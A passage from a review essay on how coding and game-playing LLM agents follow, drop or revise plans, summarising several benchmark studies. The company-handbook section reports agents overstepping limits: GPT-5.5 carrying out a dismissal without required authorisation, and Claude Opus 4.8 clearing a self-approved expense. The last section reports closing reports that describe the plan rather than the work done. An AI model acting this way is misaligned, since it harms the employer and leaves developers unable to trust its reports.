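- Order compliance (POC) is the share that occur in the right relative order. To find it, write down the step at which each planned phase first occurs, in the plan's order. Count the longest series of those numbers that rises from left to right, skipping any that get in the way, and divide by the number of planned phases.
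- Phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned phases plus any other kinds of phase that occur.

Plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

The `nanops.py` run scores 1. Its return to patching at step 8 does not lower the score, because only the first occurrence of each phase counts. In the run that began by reproducing the bug, the four phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising series is 1, 8, 10, so three of the four phases are in order, and the score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. The run that navigated, patched and submitted contains half the phases, so at most half of the full set can be in order, and it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

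That last figure is close to the lowest score an agent is likely to get in practice. An agent can hardly fix a bug without finding the code and editing it, so even one that never read the plan would score about 0.63. An agent that carries out all four phases in order but also runs the project's existing tests scores (1 × 1 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.93. Adding a useful step therefore lowers the score nearly as much as doing a phase out of order.

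### Four models under the standard plan

Devstral-small followed the plan most closely, with an average compliance of 0.92 on the problems it solved and 0.90 on those it didn't. It covered nearly every phase in nearly perfect order, and regularly departed from the plan only by running the existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83 and 0.81, DeepSeek-R1 0.76 and 0.72, and GPT-5 mini 0.75 and 0.77. The DeepSeek models often wrote a test before looking through the code.

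GPT-5 mini lost marks mostly because it went straight from navigation to the patch. Liu and colleagues call this adaptive, saying that the model skipped reproduction on easier problems and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. The averages support this only for the problems it solved, where it covered 72 per cent of planned phases on easy problems and 85 per cent on hard ones. On the problems it failed, coverage fell from 82 per cent on easy ones to 62 per cent on hard ones. The model may have correctly identified which problems needed a test, or the hard bugs it could reproduce may just have been the ones it could fix.

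### What a changed plan should do

Compliance with a sensible plan cannot show why an agent complied. Besides executing the plan as a program or consulting it as a resource, the agent may be following a trained-in routine, a way of working that the model learned in training and follows without being given a plan. The seven altered settings help to separate the three, because they predict different responses:

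| Change | Plan as program | Plan as resource | Trained-in routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the plan | Nothing left to execute | Worse work where the agent needed guidance | No change |
| Cut a phase | The phase disappears | The phase becomes rarer | The phase stays |
| Add a phase | It appears in its place | It appears where it seems useful | It appears only if it was already a habit |
| Reorder the phases | New order | New order if it seems workable | Old order |
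| Repeat the plan | No effect, as an executive keeps its place | Helps if the agent had lost sight of the plan | No effect |

The next table gives average compliance with whichever plan the agent received. The first number in each cell is for solved problems and the second is for unsolved ones.

| Setting | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
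| No reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| No validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Reordered | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Reminder | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

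The DeepSeek-R1 column is mostly unusable below the first row. The model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction, and in 413 when the plan asked for a closing summary. The scaffold ends a run after repeated errors like these, so many of the runs did not reach the later phases. Liu and colleagues suspect that training taught DeepSeek-R1 to favor short-term reward, but they did not test this. It is unclear why asking for a closing summary would cause malformed tool calls earlier in the run.

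### Routines that survive the plan

Devstral-small has the clearest routine. With no plan, most of its runs still went through the four standard phases in the standard order, with a few extras in between. When given the reordered plan, it still reproduced the bug before patching it. In the runs that solved the problem, it covered 99 per cent of the phases but scored only 0.75 for order, which is exactly the score for keeping the old order every time.

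Devstral-small also kept working in its usual way when the plan left out reproduction. With three planned phases, an agent that adds only the existing tests has a fidelity of 0.75, and one that adds two kinds of phase has 0.6. Devstral-small averaged 0.53 in its solved runs. So although it was the most compliant of the four models, its compliance gives the least evidence that it was following the plan.

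GPT-5 mini's usual workflow also overlaps with the standard plan, though it often omits reproduction. But it adjusted more when the plan changed. Its compliance rose to nearly 0.9 when the plan omitted reproduction, and running the existing tests would account for almost all of the remaining shortfall. When the new plan put those tests first, GPT-5 mini consistently ran them first, whereas Devstral-small navigated before running them.

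Habit alone does not explain the behavior of even these two models, since they were less likely to carry out the reproduction phase when the plan omitted it than when they had no plan. Similarly, a person given instructions that lack an obvious step may assume that someone left it out on purpose.

Without a plan, the DeepSeek models had much simpler routines. They mostly navigated and patched, and skipped reproduction or validation. With the standard plan, DeepSeek-V3 covered a little over three of the four phases. The plan evidently changed what it did without determining the sequence, as the resource view predicts. Its response to the reordered plan is harder to interpret, because it often patched straight after navigating, as that plan specified, but also did so without a plan.

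Added phases worked best when they took little extra work. A summary at the end barely changed the behaviour of three of the models. When the plan began with running the existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 covered only 56 to 59 per cent of the six planned phases and solved fewer problems. Liu and colleagues think the long test output led it to work on setting up the test environment instead of on the bug.

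These agents departed from their plans rather than executing them like programs. Devstral-small did something the plan hadn't asked for in nearly every run, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini regularly left out things the plan had asked for.

The source of the routines is less certain. Liu and colleagues attribute them to fine-tuning and suggest that models may have trained on successful repairs of the same bugs, but they didn't have the training data to check. Outside coding, *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models often override an unusual instruction they are able to follow and solve the problem in a familiar way, for instance by treating a simple puzzle as if it were a harder standard one.

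### Reminders

If an agent merely loses track of its plan as the prompt grows, repeating the plan should help. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps and report that all four models solved more problems.

Compliance, though, rose by only 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3 and changed by no more than 0.01 for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, so the reminders can't have worked mainly by making these agents carry out more of the planned phases. Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to reminders bringing the agent back from side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories. The metric would miss that, since it counts aimless reading as navigation. The paper also describes compliance as similar for every model except DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-R1's compliance fell from 0.72 to 0.42 on unsolved problems.

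The experiment did not test having the scaffold repeat something other than the plan, such as the bug report or a bare instruction to keep going. Either might have refocused the agent just as well. Other evidence does suggest that an instruction given at the start wears off. In *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026), researchers warned models before a mathematics problem that it contained an unusual condition. Familiar patterns often overrode the warning once the chain of thought was under way, though it was enough for some models and problems.

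### Whether following the plan helps

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small solved 64.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5 mini 56.3 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 39.4 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 38.4 per cent. Devstral-small was also the most compliant model, but GPT-5 mini came second with about the lowest compliance.

Liu and colleagues conclude that following the plan helps all four models, but the averages within each model only weakly support this. Solved runs were more compliant than unsolved ones by 0.02 to 0.04 for three models, and less compliant by 0.02 for GPT-5 mini. On hard problems, solved runs were much more compliant for DeepSeek-V3 (0.88 against 0.64) and GPT-5 mini (0.83 against 0.68), but there was almost no difference for the other two. Failure could also cause low compliance rather than result from it, because an agent that gets stuck on the patch never reaches validation, which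 lowers its compliance score.

The cybersecurity results in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) have the same problem. When the two unnamed models succeeded, they typically scored above 85 per cent for following their instructions. In one set of failed runs, with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, one model still scored 100 per cent and the other about 40. But the measure of adherence includes completing the task as expected, so successful runs score well partly by definition.

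Changing the plan gives better evidence about success than comparing averages does. Removing it lowered the success rate of every model, slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and substantially for DeepSeek-R1. This fits the idea that a plan matters most to a model without a suitable routine. Leaving reproduction out of the plan lowered success more than giving no plan. GPT-5 mini's success rate also fell sharply when the plan left out validation, which the model relies on to catch and correct bad patches.

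Each model also solved between 11 and 34 problems without the plan that it failed to solve with it. In the cases that Liu and colleagues read, the agent had followed the plan, written an incorrect reproduction test and then kept revising its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues find this alarming as well as interesting, because a model that fixes a bug without investigating it may have seen the fix in training.

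Chance accounts for much of the difference between individual runs. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, and the results differed significantly between runs. For DeepSeek-R1, the outcome varied on roughly two in five problems. They therefore repeated their comparisons on only the problems whose outcome never varied, between 287 and 401 for each model. Average compliance stayed nearly the same. The number of problems solved only without a plan fell from 34 to 4 for GPT-5 mini and from 28 to 16 for Devstral-small. DeepSeek-V3's small gain from the reordered plan, from 191 solved problems to 196, became a negligible loss. This control removes much of the noise but not all of it, because a fourth run of the standard plan would probably have changed some of the "stable" outcomes.

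On SWE-bench Pro, compliance fell by 13 per cent on average. The DeepSeek models kept going back and forth between navigation and patching and often never reached validation. Agents also gave up sooner on writing their own tests and used the existing ones instead. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to harder problems and less contamination. However, the sample had only 31 problems, chosen because at least one of the models could solve them under the standard plan, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

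The plan in all these runs is also very coarse. Oota and colleagues kept a plan the model had written in the prompt and checked every step. Only 12 to 25 per cent of bug-fixing runs carried out all the steps in order.

### Newer coding models

As of late 2026, the four models in the study are old or small. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the leading models of late 2025 on the same 500 problems. They used mini-SWE-agent, a simpler scaffold whose prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves whether and how to do so up to the model.

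The models had very different habits. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for 2.4 per cent of the problems, Gemini 3 Pro for 62.0 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 for 83.6 per cent and MiniMax M2 for 98.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 still solved 71.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 74.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. (It could have tested its patches in other ways, such as running existing tests or typing a quick check into the command line.)

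Chen and colleagues then told two models to write tests and two others not to. The table shows how many of the 500 runs contained a new test file and how many problems each model solved.

| Model | Instruction | Runs with new tests, before → after | Problems solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 12 → 478 | 359 → 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 310 → 489 | 371 → 366 |
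| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 488 → 151 | 317 → 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 442 → 73 | 300 → 291 |

An explicit instruction could nearly reverse a model's habit, so these routines look like defaults that the prompt can override, though not always completely. Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote tests in 30 per cent of its runs after being told not to write any. The instruction was also more direct than a plan. Chen and colleagues explicitly asked for or forbade one behaviour, whereas Devstral-small had to detect that two phases in a list had been swapped.

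None of the differences in the number of problems solved was statistically significant. Banning tests could still have caused a real loss, of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged, but it solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Some of those changes are probably due to chance.

### Company handbooks

The best test of 2026's frontier models is outside coding, and it gives agents rules to follow instead of a sequence of phases. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks in simulated companies, each with its own procedures manual of 20 to 124 pages. The request could be as short as an instruction to handle the day's emails according to the manual. A typical run took about 17 steps and 30 tool calls. Code then checked what the agent had done and whether it had done anything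 forbidden.

Claude Fable 5 performed best, meeting every criterion in 36.2 per cent of its runs, compared with 23.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring is strict. Tasks averaged 12.7 criteria, so an agent that met each one independently 92 per cent of the time would score about the same as Claude Fable 5. Allowing one failure per run raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9 to about 46 per cent. But the missed criterion was often an approval or a limit on what the agent could do, which would matter to a company.

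One manual allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately. In every run that Panavas and colleagues examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal, revoked the employee's access and announced the departure. In one run, it did so after searching for written authorisation from the two people and finding none. In a finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst had approved their own expense of $7,500, but then wrongly concluded that the analyst was the company's financial controller and cleared the item. More reasoning helped some models follow the rules, made no difference to others, and made one worse.

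Panavas and colleagues conclude that a manual works as "one more retrieved source" whose influence fades as the run goes on. This resembles Agre and Chapman's description of a plan as a resource, but here it is a fault, because an agent is supposed to obey a rule about who may dismiss people, whereas someone following directions to a subway station can improvise. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules in code outside the model. They work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data, and they offer the tasks for training as well as testing.

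An agent that always followed the manual would also fail some of the tasks, because in those tasks an email from the manual's author changes the procedure.

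## When to keep a plan and when to replace it

By step 20 of a bug fix, an agent has usually gathered a lot of information that it didn't have when it wrote its plan. It may have read files that the plan doesn't mention, or found that the bug is in a different part of the program than the plan assumed. If it sticks to the old plan, it can waste many steps on work that no longer makes sense. But an agent that writes a new plan at every step has to generate extra text each time, and it may keep changing direction before any of its plans has had time to work.

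### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers were measuring this trade-off before language-model agents existed. In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described a grid on which a simulated robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and vanish while the robot thinks or moves, at a rate the experimenter sets. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way for the robot to ration its thinking to depend on its environment.

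*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that differed in how readily they reconsidered their plans. A bold agent finished its plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agent scored better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one spent much of its time confirming plans that were still good, but it did worse when the world changed fast, because it kept heading for holes that had already vanished. The results also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

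Bratman argued that a plan saves effort by resisting reconsideration. In the Tileworld, this was true only while the world stayed close to what the plan assumed. Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would lead to a better plan, but it usually can't tell without reconsidering. It has to rely on something that takes less computation to check, such as the number of steps since it last planned or an unexpected observation.

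In the Tileworld, an agent can miss holes because they vanish while it thinks. Most test environments for language models don't change until the model answers. If frequent replanning still makes an agent play worse in these environments, the cause must be something other than the time spent thinking.

### What a new plan is worth

In Paglieri and colleagues' agent, the model decides at each step whether to keep its plan or write a new one. When it writes a new plan, the scaffold removes the old one from the prompt.

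The benefit of switching, which Paglieri and colleagues call the planning advantage, is

A(cₜ) = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)]

Here cₜ is the context, pₜ is the new plan and pₜ₋₁ is the old one. V is the total reward the agent can expect from now on with a given plan, and E averages over the new plans the model might write. The advantage usually grows as the old plan becomes outdated. In a survival game, a plan such as "find iron" still applies after most surprises but gives little guidance, while a list of exact moves gives a lot of guidance but is soon out of date.

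Against the advantage they set three costs:

C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The token cost is proportional to the length of the plan. The latency cost reflects the time spent planning, and it is zero in the experiments because the games do not advance while the agent plans. The noise cost covers erratic behaviour, such as switching back and forth between two subgoals. It is modelled as k · f · (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k is a constant. Frequent planning therefore adds little to this cost unless the plans are poor.

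As an invented example, suppose a new plan would add 0.05 reward for every step since the last one. A plan has 100 tokens and each token subtracts 0.001 from the reward, so writing one subtracts 0.10. An agent that plans every *n* steps has f = 1/n, so with k = 1 and Q = 0.6 its noise cost is 0.40/n.

| Steps since the last plan | Gain from a new plan | Token cost | Noise cost | Gain minus costs |
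|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The agent breaks even at four steps and should replan soon after. If a monster appears at step 2 and makes the old plan dangerous, the gain from replanning might jump to 0.60 against penalties of 0.30, so the agent should replan at once.

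The surplus at eight steps is no reason to wait, because it grows only as the old plan gets worse. The definition is also a little too simple, because it only compares replanning now with keeping the old plan. A real agent can also replan a step later, when it may know more, so an agent that followed the rule exactly could replan too early.

The model doesn't calculate this trade-off. Paglieri and colleagues hoped it would learn to make the trade-off through reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. At first they also penalised overly frequent planning, long replies and invalid actions. The agents often responded by not planning at all, so the researchers dropped the penalties.

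### How often to plan

Paglieri and colleagues ran most of their tests in Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers food and materials, makes tools, fights monsters, and can unlock 22 achievements. The table shows the average score, as a share of the maximum, and the average number of tokens written. The large model is Llama-3.3-70B and the small one is Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Training on the game | When it plans | Score | Tokens |
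|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | None | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Large | None | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Large | None | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Small | Imitation | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| Small | Imitation | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Small | Reinforcement | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Small | Reinforcement | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Small | Both | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
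| Small | Both | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Without training, the large model did best when it planned every four steps. Planning at every step scored about the same as never planning and used 69 times as many tokens. The differences in score are small, though, with less than one achievement between the large model's best and worst results.

In a second game, the agent has to find its way to a target through a network in which it can see only the nearby nodes. The researchers counted how often it backtracked to the node it had just left. Agents that planned at every step backtracked most often, and they reached the target less often than agents that planned less. Paglieri and colleagues think constant planning makes an agent keep changing its plan. Agents that never planned also backtracked often, so a plan seems to help partly by keeping the agent on one course for a while.

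They call the best rate a "Goldilocks" frequency and describe it as a consistent trend across models and games, but the results are not entirely consistent. In the network game, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it never planned or planned roughly once, at the start. In Crafter it did badly when it planned at every step, but this was partly a formatting problem that had little to do with changing plans: it confused the markers around a plan with the ones it uses for its own reasoning.

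Prompting untrained models to plan only when necessary didn't work either. They tended to plan at every step or never.

### Learning from plans

The researchers then had the large model play 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at intervals of 2 to 12 steps, and trained the small model to imitate it. A copy of the small model trained on both the plans and the actions scored 0.343, while a copy trained on the same actions without the plans scored 0.286.

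Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a plan gives the reasons for the actions that follow, which makes them easier to learn. That is plausible, but the first copy also wrote plans while it played, so the comparison can't distinguish between the benefit of learning from plans and the benefit of having one in the prompt.

Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the planning copy's score to 0.387, while the other copy reached 0.298. Without imitation first, the model with the option to plan wrote more than ten thousand tokens per game and scored lower than a copy that never planned. The trained small model slightly beat the large model's best result with 85 per cent fewer tokens, although only the small model had trained on the game.

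As training went on, the agent planned less often and wrote shorter plans. In a separate set of runs, the researchers subtracted 0.001 or 0.005 from its reward for each token of a plan. The agent cut its planning further, and its score hardly changed. They think the model had by then absorbed much of the planning into its weights. If so, the written plans mattered more while the model was learning the game than once it could play. This would be another trained-in routine, like the ones Liu and colleagues found in bug fixing.

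The learned timing was also sensitive to the penalty that this kind of training normally includes for moving too far from the original model. With a weak penalty, the agent ended up planning only once, at the start of each game.

GPT-5 mini judged that even the best agent completed only 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps, and that it replaced another 41 per cent for a good reason, such as a new threat. That leaves about two plans in five that the agent neither completed in time nor had a clear reason to replace. Before reinforcement learning, the agent completed 16 per cent of its plans in time and replaced 35 per cent for a good reason.

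### Plans from a person

The trained agent could also take plans from a human player, who decided what the plan was and when to change it. No agent finished Crafter alone, which requires collecting a diamond. The agent that had gone through both kinds of training finished the game when a person wrote its plans. The person told it to go east and look for iron, then to find a good place for a crafting table and a furnace, then to put the two close together, and finally to make an iron pickaxe and fetch the diamond. In another run, a person had the agent seal itself into a cave for the night, which it had never done in training.

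So the agent could carry out better plans than it could write, at least sometimes. The diamond run came after about 20 attempts, and Paglieri and colleagues don't give success rates that would show how much the human plans helped on average. They say this agent followed instructions more reliably than the untrained model or the one trained only by imitation. It could still fail at a sound plan. In one run it tried to make an item without checking that a furnace was within reach.

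### A plan in the prompt and a plan in code

Paglieri and colleagues left the plan in the prompt, where the model could ignore it. Oota and colleagues compared this setup with having no written plan and with having code run the plan step by step. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 500 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and website tasks from Mind2Web (1,341) and WebArena (204).

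For plans in the prompt, a rule-based program compared each plan with what the agent did. A run counted as keeping its plan if every step the program could check happened in the planned order, even with extra actions in between. The table gives the range across the three models for the percentage of runs that kept their plan.

| Tasks | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
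| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

These ranges come from the detailed results for each model, which don't fully match the paper's summary. The summary gives 22 to 45 per cent for the first three sets of tasks, but Gemma-4-26B kept only 12 per cent of its bug-fixing plans. For WebArena, the summary gives 66 to 69 per cent, but the detailed results range from 42 to 68.

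Part of the decline with length occurs because one missed step fails the whole run. An agent that carries out each step in order with a probability of 0.82 will follow 37 per cent of five-step plans in full (0.82⁵), 25 per cent of seven-step plans and 14 per cent of ten-step plans. The actual decline on ALFWorld is steeper. Longer plans probably go with harder tasks, and every run had a limit of 24 actions, so some agents may have run out of actions before the last steps.

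Some long plans were also impossible to complete as written. One plan for heating a tomato had one path for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato in one place has no reason to follow the other path. Oota and colleagues warn that such plans aren't comparable with ordinary lists, and few runs used them.

The checking program has a more basic problem, which is that people don't agree on the right answer. Two annotators independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and gave the same verdict on 71. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

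κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each of them. The program is therefore about as good as a second person, but neither is very reliable. The decline with length is large enough that it would still appear despite a lot of such error, but the exact percentages may be wrong. Nobody checked the program against people on the other three sets of tasks.

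An agent can also fail a check without having forgotten its plan. It may have skipped a step that turned out to be unnecessary, as the robot Shakey could. In one run where the agent did keep its plan, it had to put two pillows on a sofa, one after the other. It found both on the same armchair and tried to take the second before delivering the first. This was sensible, but under slightly different rules the agent might have lost its score for it.

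Oota and colleagues didn't apply this check when code ran the plan, because the code fixes the order of the steps. But the agent may still not finish them. With a fixed plan run by code, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step in 59 per cent of household tasks but in only 1 per cent of bug-fixing tasks, where it finished an average of 1.4 of 4.8 steps. It still fixed 37 per cent of the bugs, presumably because it often did the work of several steps during the first one or two.

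### Fixed plans against revised plans

Oota and colleagues also ran every task with each of their four executors. Two of these, the fixed-plan executor and the sequential one, differ mainly in whether the plan can change. The table shows the percentage of tasks each of these two solved, with the fixed-plan executor first.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.6 / 63.3 | 55.0 / 66.2 | 51.5 / 55.0 |
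| Mind2Web | 4.8 / 5.3 | 3.6 / 3.2 | 14.7 / 11.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.2 / 39.5 | 30.3 / 23.9 | 24.7 / 17.0 |
| WebArena | 37.2 / 38.9 | 36.4 / 31.5 | 29.0 / 36.4 |

Revision helped all three models on ALFWorld. An agent there often doesn't know where an object is until it looks, so a fixed plan to get a mug from the countertop fails if the mug is in a cupboard. On bug fixes, the fixed plan did better for two of the three models, by 6 to 8 percentage points. The code doesn't change until the agent edits it, and a plan as general as "find the fault, then fix it" rarely needs revising. Each revision then gives the model another chance to drop a step it needed.

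This resembles the Tileworld result, with new information in place of a changing world. The explanation is only a guess, though, because Oota and colleagues didn't test why revision hurt. The effect of revision also seems to depend on the model. DeepSeek-V4 did at least slightly better with revision on all four sets of tasks, while Qwen3.6-35B did better only on ALFWorld.

### The rise from 0.48 to 0.92

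The abstract of the same paper reports that running plans in code raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. Both figures are for DeepSeek-V4. With a plan in its prompt and only one attempt per task, the agent scored 0.48, hardly better than the 0.44 it scored with no plan. The 0.92 is for the search executor, which averaged 3.3 attempts per task and kept the one its judge preferred. Search was also the best of the four executors on these tasks, and the researchers picked it for this comparison after seeing the results.

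To find out how much the extra attempts contributed, Oota and colleagues ran the ordinary ReAct loop three times without a written plan and had the same judge choose among the runs.

| ALFWorld tasks solved | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one run | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| ReAct, three runs, judge chooses | 52.6% | 66.4% |
| ReAct, at least one of three runs succeeds | 60.0% | 75.8% |
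| Search | 91.8% | 79.6% |

The retries account for about half of search's advantage over a single run for Qwen3.6-35B, and less than a fifth for DeepSeek-V4. (The main text gives slightly different margins.) On bug fixes, three ordinary runs with a judge did marginally better than search for both models.

The remaining advantage on ALFWorld may come from the variety of the plans rather than from enforcing them. Search tries different plans, so one attempt may begin at the fridge and the next at the countertop, while three unplanned runs may all begin in the same place. A better control would put each search plan into the prompt of an ordinary loop and let the judge choose among those runs.

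The executor with an orchestrator and workers gives stronger evidence for running plans in code, because it makes only one attempt. DeepSeek-V4 solved 84.0 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks with it. But this executor calls the model more often than the ordinary loop, and it always uses a plan with nested subgoals. When the plan was only in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4 chose a simple step-by-step plan for most tasks. The two conditions therefore differ in the type of plan as well as how strictly the agent had to follow it.

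The fairest comparison lets the model choose the structure in both cases. With the matching executor, DeepSeek-V4 solved 72.1 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48.0 per cent with the plan in the prompt. On bug fixes it solved 41.5 per cent compared with 36.0, and on WebArena 46.0 compared with 47.2. Over all three models and four sets of tasks, the executor did better in 10 of 12 cases. Running a plan in code probably does help, then, but usually by much less than the headline figures suggest. (Some of these runs still used search, with its extra attempts.)

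The models were poor at choosing a structure. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it picked each structure the same. The shuffled choices did about as well as the real ones. Having DeepSeek-V4 reason before it chose lowered its success rate on ALFWorld from 72.1 to 65.6 per cent. Eight worked examples in the prompt helped in most cases, though often only slightly.

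Choosing the right executor for every task wouldn't have gained much over trying again. With a perfect choice among the four executors, DeepSeek-V4 would have solved 95.3 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. Running search three times solved 97.8 per cent at least once, but took about ten attempts per task.

A plan's apparent quality was also a weak predictor of the agent's success. A language model rated DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. The plans left in the prompt averaged 2.84 and the search plans 2.53, although search solved nearly twice as many tasks. Within each arrangement, the correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task was at most 0.18.

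## Abandoned plans and the reports written afterwards

Most of the agents described so far worked on benchmark tasks, with no user to interrupt them. In ordinary use, a developer gives an agent a job, may change the job halfway through, and then reads a closing message about what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the plans, actions and closing messages from 5,851 real coding sessions. Agents often left planned steps undone, and the further the work departed from the plan, the more the closing message resembled the plan instead of the work.

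### Three records of each session

The sessions come from a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Developers contribute by installing a logging tool and publishing the logs with their code, so they are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most users. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release, in which 83 per cent of the sessions were with Claude Code. The collection has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions.

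They translated three records from each session into a shared vocabulary of six action types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists and subagents) and other. For example, "I'll read the config, then update the handler, then run the tests" becomes read, write, execute.

| Record | Where it comes from | What determines the action type |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | To-do lists, the model's visible reasoning, and earlier messages with phrases such as "I'll" or "next" | The wording |
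| Log | Every tool call | The tool and the command |
| Report | The agent's last message | The wording |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, extracted the steps from the prose plans and the claims from the reports. The researchers checked 171 of the extracted steps by hand and found that 33 were not in the agent's text, often because the model had treated a description of a fix as an intention. The model also missed an intention in 9 of 50 passages. This was still better than the standard the researchers had set in advance.

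They then pooled all the plans in a session into one. An agent usually writes its to-do list early and bases it on the user's request, while a prose plan tends to come later and cover the next few steps in the code. The two kinds of plan had little in common in the 535 sessions that contained both. Pooling also counts any steps dropped from the first plan as departures, even if the agent replaced that plan with a better one and followed the new one exactly.

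### Measuring divergence

For a plan P and a log L, divergence is

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Here |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of action types that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write a fix and run the tests, but it reads the file, runs the tests and then writes the fix. The longest common subsequence has two items (either read and write, or read and run), so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, although the agent abandoned no step. The score is the same whether the agent sensibly ran the tests early to see which one failed or made the mistake of handing over an untested fix.

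Comparing only the types of action can also miss a real departure from the plan. If an agent plans to edit the parser and then the documentation, but edits the parser twice, the planned and actual actions are both recorded as "write, write". The measured divergence is zero even though the agent never edited the documentation.

Long logs make low scores easy to get by chance. The median plan had six steps and the median log had 59 actions. If each action were chosen at random from reading, writing and executing with equal probability, any given six steps of those types would appear in order within about 18 actions on average, so a log of 59 would almost always contain them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't compare their results with shuffled logs, which would show how much of the apparent plan-following is due to chance.

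### Steps left undone

Both a plan and a log were recovered from 2,646 sessions. Mean divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of their stated steps. Abandoned steps can't be part of the common subsequence, so they account for most of the divergence. Changes of order account for only about 8 percentage points.

That rate is hard to interpret. A typical log has 59 actions, so a planned read or edit should rarely go unmatched. Many of the missing steps may therefore come from short sessions, or from types that are more common in plans than among tool calls, but the paper gives no breakdown by type. Some of the missing steps were also probably never in the text, and Haiku identified them by mistake.

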